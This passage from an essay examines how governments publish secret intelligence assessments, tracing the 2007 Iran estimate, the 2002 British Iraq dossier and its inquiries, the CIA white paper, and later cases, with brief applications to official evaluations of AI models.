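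The release also exposed some of the agencies' secrets, although the key judgments contained none of the evidence. Government Executive reports that senior officials later revealed in media interviews that US spies had intercepted Iranian phone calls, captured a laptop with nuclear designs and obtained a journal about the programme. McConnell said the release could make it much harder to collect intelligence on Iran. The agencies had published a surprising conclusion without its evidence, so people wanted to see the evidence, and officials disclosed some of it informally without carefully reviewing what was safe to reveal.

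### Whether the finding was right

The agencies stood by their judgment. Treverton lists senior officials who repeated it in 2010, 2011 and 2012. Twelve years after the estimate, Fingar wrote in a retrospective, *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, that repeated reviews using newer information had confirmed the main findings.

These reviews are weaker evidence than they sound, because the agencies were checking their own work with information that outsiders couldn't see. In December 2015, the UN's nuclear inspectors provided a partly independent test. They reported that Iran had done some weapons research after 2003, until as late as 2009, but they still placed the organised effort before the end of 2003. So the agencies were right about the main programme, and the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council were right to have less confidence that everything had stopped.

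### What McConnell, Fingar and Treverton concluded

McConnell still wanted to keep key judgments secret, but he told his staff to write them with full context in case somebody released them anyway. He said he should have opened the 2007 judgments with the three parts of a weapons programme and made clear that Iran was continuing with two of them.

Fingar also hoped that future estimates would stay classified. In his retrospective, he argued for delaying the release of most intelligence assessments on controversial subjects and for protecting the identities of the people who write them. A delay would let the political argument cool before the analysts became part of it.

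Treverton drew the opposite conclusion about secrecy and advised analysts to assume from the start that the public will see the key judgments. Congress can ask for an estimate, many people will read it, and whatever they find surprising will probably leak. He also wanted a regular channel for warning an administration about an upcoming finding without giving it any say over the conclusion.

McConnell and Treverton both want key judgments that an outsider can understand. But McConnell's October guidance had told analysts not to write for publication, which makes it difficult to give the public enough context. His later advice in effect abandons half of his earlier policy. The two still disagree about whether the prospect of publication makes analysts timid. Treverton thinks analysts can add context without softening unwelcome conclusions.

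The conflict between Fingar and Treverton is more serious, because delay works only if the secret doesn't leak. Delay also does more harm when the old judgment is already public. If Bush had waited six months, American diplomats would have spent that time asking other governments for sanctions while knowing that the published case for them was partly wrong. Fingar himself thought the world had to know about the change, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for delay. His proposal makes more sense for a new subject, on which officials have said nothing that needs correcting.

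Protecting names is much easier to combine with the other advice, because a government can publish a finding at once without naming its drafters. Anonymity wouldn't have helped Fingar, whose job was public, but it could help junior staff.

Hadley suggested that analysts could present uncertainty in a pie chart, with each slice representing a question about Iran and its size showing how much the answer matters to the United States. The slice for warhead design would have been smaller than the one for enrichment, so a reader could have seen that the agencies had high confidence about the less important question. But someone has to decide how important each question is, and in a dispute over war that decision is political as well as analytical.

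### The public assessment of 2025

The 2007 finding came up again on 25 March 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. She said that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not authorised the programme he suspended in 2003. *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* gives her words in full.

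On 17 June, with Israel already bombing Iran, President Donald Trump told reporters that the country was "very close" to having a weapon. Axios' *Trump dismisses Gabbard's testimony on Iran nukes* (2025) reports that when they reminded him of Gabbard's testimony, he answered, "I don't care what she said." Gabbard then said that she and the president were saying the same thing. On 21 June, US forces struck three Iranian sites.

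The two statements were about different things, much as in 2007. Gabbard had also testified that Iran's enriched uranium was at an unprecedented level, so Iran could be close to bomb-grade material without having decided to build a bomb. But Trump also claimed that Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb. Sherman (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, found that experts expected a usable bomb to take from months to two years.

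The public assessment didn't prevent the strikes, but it let reporters challenge Trump four days beforehand. It also showed voters that he was overruling his agencies, when they might otherwise have assumed he was relying on them. Bush had felt constrained by a similar finding. The two presidents probably reacted differently because Bush had built his diplomacy on the agencies' judgments and couldn't easily disown them, whereas Trump was willing to say he didn't care.

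A similar contradiction appeared after Trump went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, citing an "imminent threat". Gabbard wrote in her testimony for a Senate hearing on 18 March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. She didn't repeat this when she spoke, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). Arab News' article of the same title reports that, when questioned, she said she hadn't had time to read out the full text, and that she didn't dispute the finding. The next day she again said that only the president could decide whether a threat was imminent, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026).

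Senators could press her because they had the written text. They can do less about subjects that officials leave out. Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026) notes that, for the first time in nearly a decade, the assessment didn't cover foreign threats to US elections. Because the assessments are published regularly, readers can compare them and notice such a gap, but they can't tell what the missing section would have contained.

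### Findings about AI

Officials could easily repeat the mistake about Iran's "program" with AI. Suppose the NSA decides a new model falls below its secret threshold, and the developer announces that the government doesn't consider it a covered frontier model. Customers may conclude that the model is safe. But the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so they would learn nothing about whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. A footnote defining the term wouldn't prevent this, because readers would remember the announcement without the footnote.

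Hadley's dilemma could also recur. CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, and if a classified test later contradicted one, officials would have to correct a public finding without showing the evidence. In 2007 Hadley and McConnell kept to the agreed text largely because Congress had the classified version and could catch them if they didn't. Congress may never see the NSA's results on AI models, so an official could publish a slanted version with less risk of being caught.

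In 2007, only a few intelligence services could investigate whether Iranian engineers had stopped designing a warhead, but any competent research group can test an AI model once it is on sale or free to download. If the official finding about a model is wrong, outside researchers may be able to show it within weeks. They can't test unreleased models, which are the ones the government reviews in secret.

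Delay does more harm for AI than it did for Iran. The judgment about Iran's weapons programme was still useful after 17 years, but a judgment about a frontier model may be out of date within a year because developers will have replaced the model. It can still be reasonable to wait a few weeks while a developer fixes a model that gives dangerous help. But if release waits for a political argument to cool, as Fingar recommends, the finding could easily stop being useful before then.

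## How did the British dossier of 2002 turn an assessment into advocacy?

American officials released the 2007 judgments on Iran almost word for word because they remembered what had happened when governments rewrote intelligence about Iraq for the public. In the best documented case, British Prime Minister Tony Blair's government published a dossier, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, on 24 September 2002. It drew on a secret assessment that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) had issued fifteen days earlier. After the invasion of March 2003, searchers found no significant stocks of the chemical and biological weapons the dossier described.

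Two official inquiries show how the text changed. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, traces the drafts and emails almost day by day. The UK government's 2004 review, chaired by Lord Butler, prints passages from the secret assessments next to the public ones. The wording shifted in small steps, most of which seemed reasonable to the people taking them.

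### A firm judgement on thin evidence

Some of the overstatement was already in the secret assessment. Blair's foreign policy adviser had asked what chemical and biological weapons Iraq might use if attacked, and the JIC discussed a draft answer on 4 September. Julian Miller, who led the drafting, later said this draft was full of caveats. The committee wanted to tell ministers clearly that Saddam Hussein had the weapons and would be ready to use them. Members also asked the drafters to show which judgements had firm intelligence behind them and where the gaps were.

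The final version of 9 September opened with the key judgement that Iraq "has a chemical and biological weapons capability and Saddam is prepared to use it". The warnings about the evidence came later, in the body.

Four new reports from three sources had made the Joint Intelligence Committee more confident. According to the Butler review, none of the sources on chemical weapons knew directly that Iraq had any. Most of one source's informants had assumed it did, and another source was passing on what people in his circle believed. The review found this strikingly thin support for firmer judgements. The committee had also left out a report that most of Iraq's leaders weren't convinced they could use such weapons.

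### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Secret assessment, 9 September | Dossier, 24 September |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the evidence | "Intelligence remains limited" | Intelligence "provides a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities" |
| Speed of use | Munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes" | The Iraqi military "are able to deploy these weapons within 45 minutes" |
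| Current production | Recent intelligence "indicates" that production is taking place | Blair's foreword: intelligence has "established beyond doubt" that production has continued |

The dossier did say that intelligence couldn't reveal everything, but it left out the JIC's specific warnings. For example, the JIC had described the intelligence as "sporadic and patchy" in March, and had admitted in August that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998.

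The 45-minute claim began as a vague report that munitions took 20 minutes on average, and 45 at most, to move into place for an attack. The Assessments Staff took this to mean battlefield weapons travelling from forward stores to army units. That would be unremarkable, even a little slow, for a well-organised army. But the staff left this interpretation out of both the secret assessment and the dossier. Some newspapers thought the claim was about ballistic missiles, which would have been far more alarming.

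So the most important caveat was missing before the public drafting began. The drafters then removed some of the remaining doubt. In the draft of 16 September, they wrote that the Iraqi military "may be able" to deploy the weapons in 45 minutes, and by 19 September they had changed this to "are able". In between, a defence intelligence official objected that the claim in the summary was too strong because it came from a single source, and suggested the words "intelligence suggests". The claim appeared four times in the published dossier, only once with a similar phrase, "intelligence indicates".

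The drafters treated another mismatch differently. The summary of 16 September said that Saddam's son Qusay had authority to use the weapons, while the main text said only that he "may have" it. Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, pointed out that the main text was weaker, and the published summary adopted the weaker wording. A comment from the Prime Minister's office could therefore lead to a more cautious text, even if that wasn't the intention.

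The dossier also left out some contrary evidence. The secret assessment mentioned a report that Iraq had lost the ability to make warheads that could spread chemical and biological agents effectively, and would need six months to recover it. The dossier said only that Iraq had the expertise to make such warheads. It also said that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which might have been for enriching uranium, and that the intelligence on their purpose wasn't definitive. But it omitted that the tubes would have needed substantial re-engineering for that use. The Butler review found that this omission made a nuclear purpose look materially more likely.

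### A case to make

Officials had begun in early 2002 with a paper on weapons programmes in four countries: Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. British intelligence saw Iraq as a less serious threat overall than the other three. The government then dropped those three from the paper, which removed a comparison that might have led readers to ask why Iraq needed such urgent action.

Blair announced on 3 September that the government would publish the dossier. Newspapers were speculating that he had already decided on war, and Parliament and the public were demanding the evidence. Blair told the Butler review that the purpose was to explain why the government took the issue seriously. Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, said that in his mind the dossier was not "designed to make a case for anything". The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the government designed it to make the case for urgent action to disarm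 Iraq. Both men may have described their intentions honestly, but Scarlett's committee was writing a document that Blair needed to make an argument.

On 9 September Campbell wrote to Scarlett that the dossier had to be "the work of you and your team" and had to look like it, because its credibility depended on this. A press officer in Blair's office suggested issuing it in the JIC's name because that would interest the media more. Scarlett had a better reason for wanting control, which was to keep the text consistent with the intelligence. The arrangement kept individual statements from being invented, but it also gave a government argument the authority of a committee that had never published anything before.

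### Why the caveats went

In a normal JIC assessment, the key judgements on the front page gave the conclusions and the body gave the limits of the evidence. Experienced readers knew to look for both. The dossier's executive summary copied the form of the key judgements. Scarlett later said this was why the caveats were missing, and that nobody had deliberately left them out. This is plausible, but the drafters could easily have put the caveats in the introductory chapter on the role of intelligence.

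Some officials saw caveats as a weakness. Desmond Bowen, a senior Cabinet Office official, advised Scarlett on 11 September that caveats could make the dossier look more authentic as an assessment. But he warned that opponents of action would "add up the number of judgements on which we do not have absolute clarity". Scarlett later did not remember seeing this advice.

The same day, one of the Assessments Staff told the agencies that the Prime Minister's office wanted the document "as strong as possible within the bounds of available intelligence", and asked for any further items that could go in. Those bounds did constrain the drafters. For example, they dropped a claim that Iraq might quickly build a crude nuclear device, after a defence intelligence official objected and Scarlett agreed that no intelligence supported it. But drafters working to such an instruction will tend to choose the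 strongest wording they can defend rather than the most accurate wording, which assessors are supposed to choose.

Some of Blair's staff did not want stronger language. Godric Smith, one of his spokesmen, asked for more facts and less rhetoric. Campbell said he told Scarlett, "The drier the better". But a dry style can make a weak claim more convincing, because readers associate it with careful officials.

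The clearest case of a comment leading to a deletion came on 19 September. The draft described Saddam as willing to use these weapons "if he believes his regime is under threat". Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, called this "a bit of a problem", because it supported the argument that Britain would create the danger by attacking. The next day's draft omitted that condition.

Scarlett told Lord Hutton's inquiry that Powell's email had prompted him to look again, but that the decision was his own professional judgement. No standing JIC assessment had defined Saddam's plans as purely defensive, and recent reports suggested that he also wanted the weapons to dominate his neighbours. That was a reasonable argument for rewriting the sentence, but a poor one for omitting any equivalent of the JIC's key judgement that Iraq was unlikely to use the weapons before an attack.

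### Blair's foreword

Campbell drafted the foreword after talking to Blair, and Scarlett circulated it to the JIC for comments. Scarlett regarded it as the Prime Minister's policy statement and checked it for accuracy and consistency with the main text. He and Sir David Omand, the government's security and intelligence co-ordinator, suggested several changes, but the words "beyond doubt" remained.

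Blair defended the phrase by pointing out that he had written "I believe". He also told the Iraq Inquiry that a JIC assessment in March had described Iraq's continuing pursuit of these weapons as clear, and that "it was clear" would have had the same effect on readers. But the March assessment had also called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy". The inquiry accepted that Blair believed what he wrote, but objected that he had presented his belief as something the intelligence had established.

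Blair also called Iraq's weapons a "current and serious threat to the UK national interest", a judgement the JIC had not made. Powell had warned on 17 September that the dossier showed Saddam had the means to attack but not the motive, and "does nothing to demonstrate a threat, let alone an imminent threat". A capability evaluation of an AI model differs from a risk assessment in the same way. An early draft of the foreword had said that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London, but the published version left this out.

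Law and Whitehall custom allow a minister to argue for a policy, and officials had expected the foreword to be political. But it appeared in the same document as the assessment, and the inquiry thought it unlikely that Parliament or the public would have noticed that the two had different authors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claims about DeepSeek in 2025 also went further than CAISI's testing, but readers could at least compare them with a separate technical report.

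### What readers could check

Powell asked on 17 September whether the government could cite any independent verification. Outsiders could compare the historical parts of the dossier with reports by UN weapons inspectors, who had left Iraq in 1998, but they could not check the new intelligence. The dossier correctly explained that protecting sources limited the detail it could include, but the Butler review said readers may have inferred that the hidden evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. Blair may have strengthened that impression when he told the House of Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

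UN inspectors tested the intelligence when they returned to Iraq in late 2002, carrying out 731 inspections in a little under four months. British leads helped them find illegally imported missile engines and some old nuclear documents, but the results were generally negative. The review found it surprising that neither ministers nor the intelligence agencies formally reassessed the evidence. Officials assumed that the intelligence was right and that Iraq was hiding the weapons.

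Publishing the dossier probably made it harder to change course. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the dossier became part of the baseline for judging Iraq's statements and the success of inspections. Once a government has told the public that weapons exist, inspections that find none can look like failures.

### Hutton, Butler and Chilcot

Lord Hutton, a senior judge, reported in January 2004 on the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert. Kelly had been drawn into a dispute over a BBC broadcast in which a reporter alleged that the government probably knew the 45-minute claim was wrong, and that Blair's office had ordered officials to have the dossier "sexed up". Hutton rejected the allegations, but he thought Blair's wish for a strong document might have subconsciously influenced the JIC's wording.

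Hutton cleared the government of inventing the claim, but he didn't decide whether the claim was credible. He concluded that his terms of reference didn't cover whether the intelligence was reliable or strong enough to justify military action.

The Butler review, which reported that July, found no evidence that anyone knowingly embellished the intelligence. It found that the dossier's judgements went "to (although not beyond) the outer limits of the intelligence available", and it called the missing warnings a serious weakness. It also judged, with hindsight, that naming the JIC as the author was a mistake, because this placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. It described the mistake as collective and did not hold Scarlett personally responsible.

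The Iraq Inquiry, which reported twelve years later, found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text or that intelligence had been improperly included. But it concluded that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons or trying to develop nuclear ones, and that the JIC should have told Blair so. It said this conclusion didn't depend on hindsight. It also said the dossier had damaged trust in government statements, especially those based on intelligence that outsiders can't verify, and that this could make it harder to win support for military action in future.

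Critics have objected to these verdicts from both sides. Major General Michael Laurie, a senior defence intelligence officer in 2002, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues had believed the dossier was meant to make a case for war. That contradicts Butler's finding that the government did not intend the dossier to support any particular course of action. Laurie's account is evidence of how people inside the system understood their task, but it can't establish what Blair intended.

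The word "improperly" also leaves a good deal out. Powell didn't order Scarlett to delete the phrase about a threat to the regime, and Scarlett had reasons for deleting it, but he did so after a complaint that the phrase was bad for the government's argument. An inquiry looking for officials who overruled the JIC would find nothing wrong here, but it might well conclude otherwise if it asked whether the text would have been the same without the political comments.

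Butler's "outer limits" finding is also hard to reconcile with some details in his own report. The dossier's individual statements may have stayed within the intelligence, but the omission about the aluminium tubes changed what a reader would reasonably conclude from them. Chilcot had been a member of the Butler review, so his agreement with it was not entirely independent.

Sir Richard Dearlove, then head of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), defended the dossier as what the agencies believed when they wrote it. Butler noted that people had found the dossier cautious, even dull, when it came out. Dearlove's defence has some merit because the central error was the JIC's own. If the government had published the secret assessment with every caveat, it would still have told the public that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Readers would have had better reasons to doubt that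 claim, but many would probably have believed it anyway.

The agencies had also failed to test some of their evidence. Defence experts had objected to the firm wording on chemical production, but their managers relied on a sensitive report that the experts were not allowed to see. SIS withdrew that report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. More careful public wording wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

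### The American white paper

American intelligence officials made similar changes without a committee of press officers like the British one. On 4 October 2002, a few days after the agencies finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, the CIA published a white paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

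- The estimate's authors often wrote "we judge" or "we assess". The white paper's authors removed many of these phrases, so opinions read like facts.
- The estimate acknowledged that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile. The white paper kept a figure for the stockpile's probable size but not the acknowledgement.
- The white paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the aluminium tubes, but not that they included the Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts.
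- Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. The white paper left this dissent out entirely.
- The white paper's key judgment on biological weapons added a possible attack on the American homeland, which the corresponding classified judgment did not mention.

The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The dissents were particularly valuable because they came from the agencies that knew most about the equipment, but readers couldn't tell this when they were told only that "some" specialists disagreed.

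Paul Pillar, a CIA analyst who helped produce the white paper, later said its purpose was to strengthen the public case for war, and that he regretted his part in it. The public could not compare the white paper with the estimate until the White House released the estimate's key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion began.

The similarity weakens the idea that Campbell's presence explains what happened in Britain. Intelligence officers can remove their own caveats when they write for a political purpose or condense cautious prose into a short summary. Keeping press officers out of the drafting is sensible, but it wouldn't be enough to preserve the caveats.

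### Separating the assessment from the case

Butler considered three ways for a government to publish intelligence in future:

- The government writes its own document, and the JIC checks the intelligence in it without lending its name.
- The government publishes its document with the intelligence and the JIC's endorsement shown separately.
- The JIC publishes a self-standing assessment with all its normal caveats, and others put it into a policy context.

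He greatly preferred the government writing its own document, because this would keep the JIC and its chairman out of public controversy. But he recognised that journalists would ask whether the JIC agreed. If ministers say yes, they are using its authority again, and if they refuse to answer, people may assume the worst. A self-standing assessment is better for readers, who can see the caveats and compare it with what ministers claim, though Butler warned that it might be less persuasive.

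In 2005 the UK government promised to separate its case from the JIC's assessment in any future presentation of intelligence, but did not say which of the three methods it would use. It also planned an internal team to challenge JIC assessments, and promised to appoint a JIC chairman who met Butler's test of being "demonstrably beyond influence". Officials produced a guide to the limits of intelligence for readers across government, but it was confidential, so it did not help the public, who had been least able to supply the missing caveats themselves.

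After Butler reported, the JIC also added a box to the front page of each assessment to describe the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. This was probably the most useful reform for anyone writing a public version, because a drafter who copies only the front page will now copy the warnings as well.

A chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus on 21 August 2013. On 29 August the British government published a short letter to Prime Minister David Cameron from Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, and separately published its legal argument for military action. Day wrote that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to have been responsible. The committee had high confidence in its assessments, except about why the Syrian government had carried out an attack of that size at that time.

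The letter avoided several of the dossier's faults. Day stated a probability and admitted the gap in the explanation that critics were most likely to ask about. Other documents made the argument for military action, so MPs could reject it while accepting his assessment. But his letter included little of the underlying intelligence, so the public still had to trust the committee.

It was also closer to the self-standing assessment than to Butler's preferred method. The government kept its case separate from the JIC's work, as it had promised, but it made the chairman's name public again.

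Cameron told MPs that there was no 100% certainty about who was responsible, and that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. They voted against the government's motion by 285 to 272 that evening. The vote shows that a better document couldn't quickly repair the trust that the dossier had damaged. It doesn't prove that being honest about uncertainty loses arguments, because many MPs doubted that air strikes would help even if the Syrian government was guilty.

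Keeping assessment separate from advocacy also depends on ministers continuing to do so. In November 2015 Cameron argued for air strikes in Syria partly by citing a JIC figure of about 70,000 opposition fighters who did not belong to extremist groups. MPs asked who these fighters were and whether they would fight the Islamic State group, but the government didn't publish a full breakdown. A minister had again used a single number from a secret assessment to support his case, without enough context for anyone to judge what it meant.

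### The Ukraine disclosures of 2022

The American and British release of intelligence before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is the strongest counterexample to a strict rule against using intelligence to persuade. Officials wanted to unite allies and discredit in advance any pretext for war that Russia might stage, and they made little effort to hide these aims.

In December 2021, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 22 January 2022, the British Foreign Office said Moscow was considering installing a friendly leader in Kyiv and named a possible candidate. On 3 February, American officials said Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack using actors and corpses. A reporter asked the State Department's spokesman for evidence and reminded him of Iraq. The spokesman replied that the evidence was the declassified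 information he had just given.

Several European governments doubted that Russia would invade. It did so on 24 February, and the central warning proved right.

One reason is that outsiders could check some of the claims. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian troops, and everyone would know within weeks or months whether Russia had invaded. By contrast, British officials could explain away every failure to find Iraqi weapons as concealment. A government that predicts a visible event has good reason to be careful, because it risks embarrassment if it is wrong.

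The purpose was different too. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council on 17 February that he was there to prevent a war, not to start one. A false warning would have damaged US credibility, but it would not have led to a US invasion. Governments can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a warning than for an attack.

The campaign still doesn't show that persuasive disclosures are generally reliable. American officials overestimated how quickly Kyiv might fall, and in April 2022 some of them told NBC News that the government had released information it had low confidence in, including a claim that Russia might be preparing to use chemical weapons. Nobody outside government could have told those claims from the better ones at the time. The disclosures were right about the invasion mainly because the intelligence was good, and a government with bad intelligence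 could have publicised it in the same way.

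## Who can find the errors in a secret assessment?

The secret assessment behind the British dossier was wrong too, so more careful wording could not have made the dossier correct. To prevent the mistake, somebody had to see the evidence, recognise how weak it was and persuade the people in charge. Officials and their critics disagree about whether secrecy makes such correction more or less likely.

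### Candour and scrutiny

Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, made the case for secrecy in his October 2007 memo on key judgments. His argument has four steps:

1. Analysts who expect the public to read their work will think about how each sentence will look in the press.
2. To avoid a fight, some of them will soften a conclusion or slant it.
3. The result is less accurate than what they really believe.
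4. Analysts therefore do more accurate work when they expect it to stay secret.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed. Aftergood quotes him as saying that someone writing a summary can hardly help wondering how a sentence will read in The New York Times. McConnell's deputy David Shedd told congressional aides that outside scrutiny makes analysts less willing to give frank opinions, according to Dawn's *US intelligence discontinues publication of reports*. But Michael Tanji, who had worked on more than one estimate, wrote that public opinion was not a factor. All three were describing what analysts think, which is hard to measure.

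The opposing argument starts from who is missing:

1. Some mistakes are visible only to people with particular knowledge, such as how a chemical weapons plant works.
2. Secrecy keeps the assessment away from some of these people.
3. The people who do see it often share the authors' assumptions or answer to the same managers.
4. If the missing experts saw the work, they would notice the mistakes and somebody would listen.
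5. Secret assessments therefore keep mistakes that open ones would lose.

Good evidence supports the third step. Best quotes a 2004 review in which senior intelligence officials found that the people drafting an estimate are usually the analysts whose earlier work it draws on. The officials also found that estimates included little informed outside opinion.

McConnell's argument is weakest where it assumes that secrecy removes the pressure to slant a judgment. John McLaughlin, who had overseen the production of estimates, told the 9/11 Commission that agencies water down judgments when they negotiate with each other, and they negotiate in secret. Robert Gates wrote that analysts sometimes feel a strong urge to show that a policy is wrong. The case for scrutiny is weakest at its fourth step, because experts can see a mistake, point it out and still lose the argument.

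### The 2002 and 2007 estimates

The classified American estimate on Iraq of October 2002 was wrong. Analysts wrote it in about four weeks under intense pressure. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that most of its major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence reports or weren't supported by them.

McConnell worried that publicity would make analysts less bold, but this estimate was too bold. As far as anyone outside the agencies knows, no analyst argued that Iraq had only minimal capabilities, and the estimate didn't address the possibility that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, had recommended in 1994 that analysts ask what it would take for an estimate to be dramatically wrong. Best notes that apparently nobody asked this about Iraq.

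Outside readers might not have done much better. Foreign intelligence services and some senior Iraqi commanders also thought Iraq had the weapons. The Energy Department's specialists saw the evidence on the aluminium tubes and dissented, but they failed to persuade most of the other agencies.

The main finding of the 2007 estimate on Iran held up even though the analysts had reason to expect publication for most of the drafting, so the estimate is weak evidence for secrecy. The agencies approved it on the understanding that it would stay classified, but McConnell had issued his memo only five weeks earlier. The government had recently released key judgments on terrorism and on Iraq, and the law that ordered the Iran estimate asked for an unclassified summary. Treverton quotes Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, saying that the estimate was certain to receive "prime time" scrutiny.

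Both estimates were classified, so classification can't explain why only one was right. New intelligence is a more likely explanation, because the June 2007 draft had largely repeated the 2005 judgments. The agencies also took longer and checked their work more carefully. The agencies that had collected the intelligence formally reviewed their sources, and a separate standards staff examined the draft.

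The public release added little to this checking because, as Fingar points out in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, most commentators had seen only the key judgments. They could do little to test the conclusion they were arguing about.

### The report Brian Jones could not see

In September 2002 Brian Jones ran the branch of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff that dealt with technical intelligence on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He was on leave when officials began drafting the dossier. When he returned on 18 September, six days before publication, his staff told him that the draft claimed more than the intelligence supported.

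Jones shared several of their concerns and put them in a memo to his managers the next day. He questioned the times in the 45-minute claim and objected that the drafters hadn't distinguished between chemical and biological weapons. He also wrote that his staff had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had continued to produce chemical agent since 1998, although they thought it probably had. He was asking the drafters to keep their conclusion but state it with less certainty.

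His managers told him that another report justified the firm wording on chemical production, but he wasn't allowed to see it. Lord Butler's review for the UK government later found that SIS had issued the report on 11 September. It came from a "new source on trial", who said that Iraq had speeded up production of chemical and biological agents and was building more facilities. SIS hoped that he would soon provide much more. To protect him, it sent the report to a very small group of senior readers.

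Dearlove, the head of SIS, briefed Blair about the source on 12 September and said that it could be important but was still unproven. The Prime Minister was hearing about intelligence that the few officials best able to judge it had not been told about. Butler thought that because the report came while everyone was working on the dossier, it may have been given more weight than a report from an untested source would normally receive.

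Jones's objections reached only his own managers. The political scientist Philip Davies (2005), in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery*, writes that the deputy chief of defence intelligence overruled him. Jones later said that the deputy chief, Tony Cragg, hadn't seen the report either and had trusted SIS's assurances that it was credible, according to The Independent's *Intelligence chief's bombshell*. The JIC had no reason to know that the experts hadn't examined the report.

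SIS withdrew the report in July 2003. After the war its officers interviewed the man who had supposedly supplied the information, and he denied having done so.

The Butler review concluded that Jones had been right to raise both concerns. It found no evidence that it would have been impossible to show the report to a few experts. Keeping it from them also deprived SIS of help from the people who could have told it whether its new source was any good.

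If Jones had seen the report, he might have made the dossier more honest by getting the word "probably" into its claim about chemical production. But he believed that Iraq probably had been producing chemical weapons, and the JIC had finished its own overconfident assessment two days before SIS issued the report. An expert reader could have reduced the false certainty, but probably wouldn't have discovered that the weapons didn't exist.

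### What became of the dissent

Unlike American estimates, JIC assessments left out minority views, so Jones could only complain to his managers. The chief of defence intelligence told Butler that he had seen Jones's minute as "part of the day-to-day process".

Jones retired in 2003 and went public in February 2004, writing that the government's expert analysts had wanted caveats on the claims and that their superiors had overruled them. Jones recalled in The Independent that Blair had called his concerns "hardly earth-shattering" and treated them as a quibble over the words "indicate" and "show". The Iraq Inquiry later in effect accepted his book, *Failing Intelligence*, as his evidence, according to its publisher, Biteback.

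Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had asked the government to send formal dissents like his directly to the JIC's chairman. The government refused because it wanted to preserve JIC members' authority over their own staff. That argument makes some sense for everyday disagreements, but in this case the managers themselves had made the mistake.

In 2005 the UK government reported that the Ministry of Defence had appointed an officer to whom defence intelligence staff could take professional concerns, including dissent. It also reported that the agencies had agreed on a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people when necessary. The procedure works only if someone who has the report recognises that a specialist needs to see it.

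### Challenge teams

A challenge team is a group of analysts who look for weaknesses in their colleagues' drafts. It can usually see most of the secret evidence and can act before anyone makes a decision, which makes it the fastest check available.

Britain set up a team to challenge intelligence assessments after the Butler review found that the JIC's Assessments Staff had little capacity to question conventional wisdom. The team also coordinated assessments of unstable countries and warnings about future threats. Its members could find gaps in an argument, but they worked for the same organisation as the analysts they challenged, so they were less likely to notice assumptions that everyone around them shared.

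Internal checkers also need some independence from the people they check. Davies describes how the checkers at SIS lost theirs over two decades. The officers who checked the quality of SIS reports once had their own director on its board. In 1979, SIS merged their directorate with the one that ran spies. After cuts in the 1990s, it put the checkers under the regional managers responsible for those operations. Those managers were under pressure to produce intelligence, and the checkers were increasingly junior. An official told Butler that the checkers had become less able to challenge a doubtful source.

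### Inspectors general and courts

An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside a US government agency and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Inspectors general can read classified files and interview analysts, so they are well placed to investigate a claim that a manager rewrote a finding. In 2015, analysts at US Central Command complained that their superiors were distorting intelligence on the Islamic State group. The Defense Department's inspector general investigated and reported in 2017 that the evidence did not show anyone had falsified the intelligence.

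However, an honest technical mistake isn't misconduct. If testers at the NSA used a weak method and concluded that a dangerous model was safe, an inspector general might find that they had followed every rule.

Courts are also unlikely to find errors themselves, though they can let other people look for them by ordering the release of an assessment. In an information lawsuit like Protect Democracy's, the judge decides whether the law allows the secrecy, not whether the assessment is correct. Judges also tend to defer to officials about the harm that disclosure would cause.

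### How many members of Congress read the 2002 estimate

Congress has more power than any other outside check. Its intelligence committees can question the analysts who wrote an estimate and refuse to fund an agency's programmes. In 2002 Congress also had a strong reason to look closely, because it was about to vote on war with Iraq.

Copies of the 92-page estimate on Iraq sat in two guarded vaults on Capitol Hill. Members of Congress could read it only in person and without staff. No more than six senators and a handful of representatives read past the five-page summary, according to aides who looked after the document, cited by the security news site OODA Loop (2004).

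Before the 2008 presidential election, The Hill asked senators whether they had read the whole estimate before the vote. In *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 said they had. The offices of another 38 said they hadn't or couldn't recall, six declined to comment and 30 didn't reply. The Senate Intelligence Committee said there was no record of who had read it, but a former senior aide was certain that fewer than ten had. The Hill also reports that aides with clearances could read the estimate, which contradicts the earlier account.

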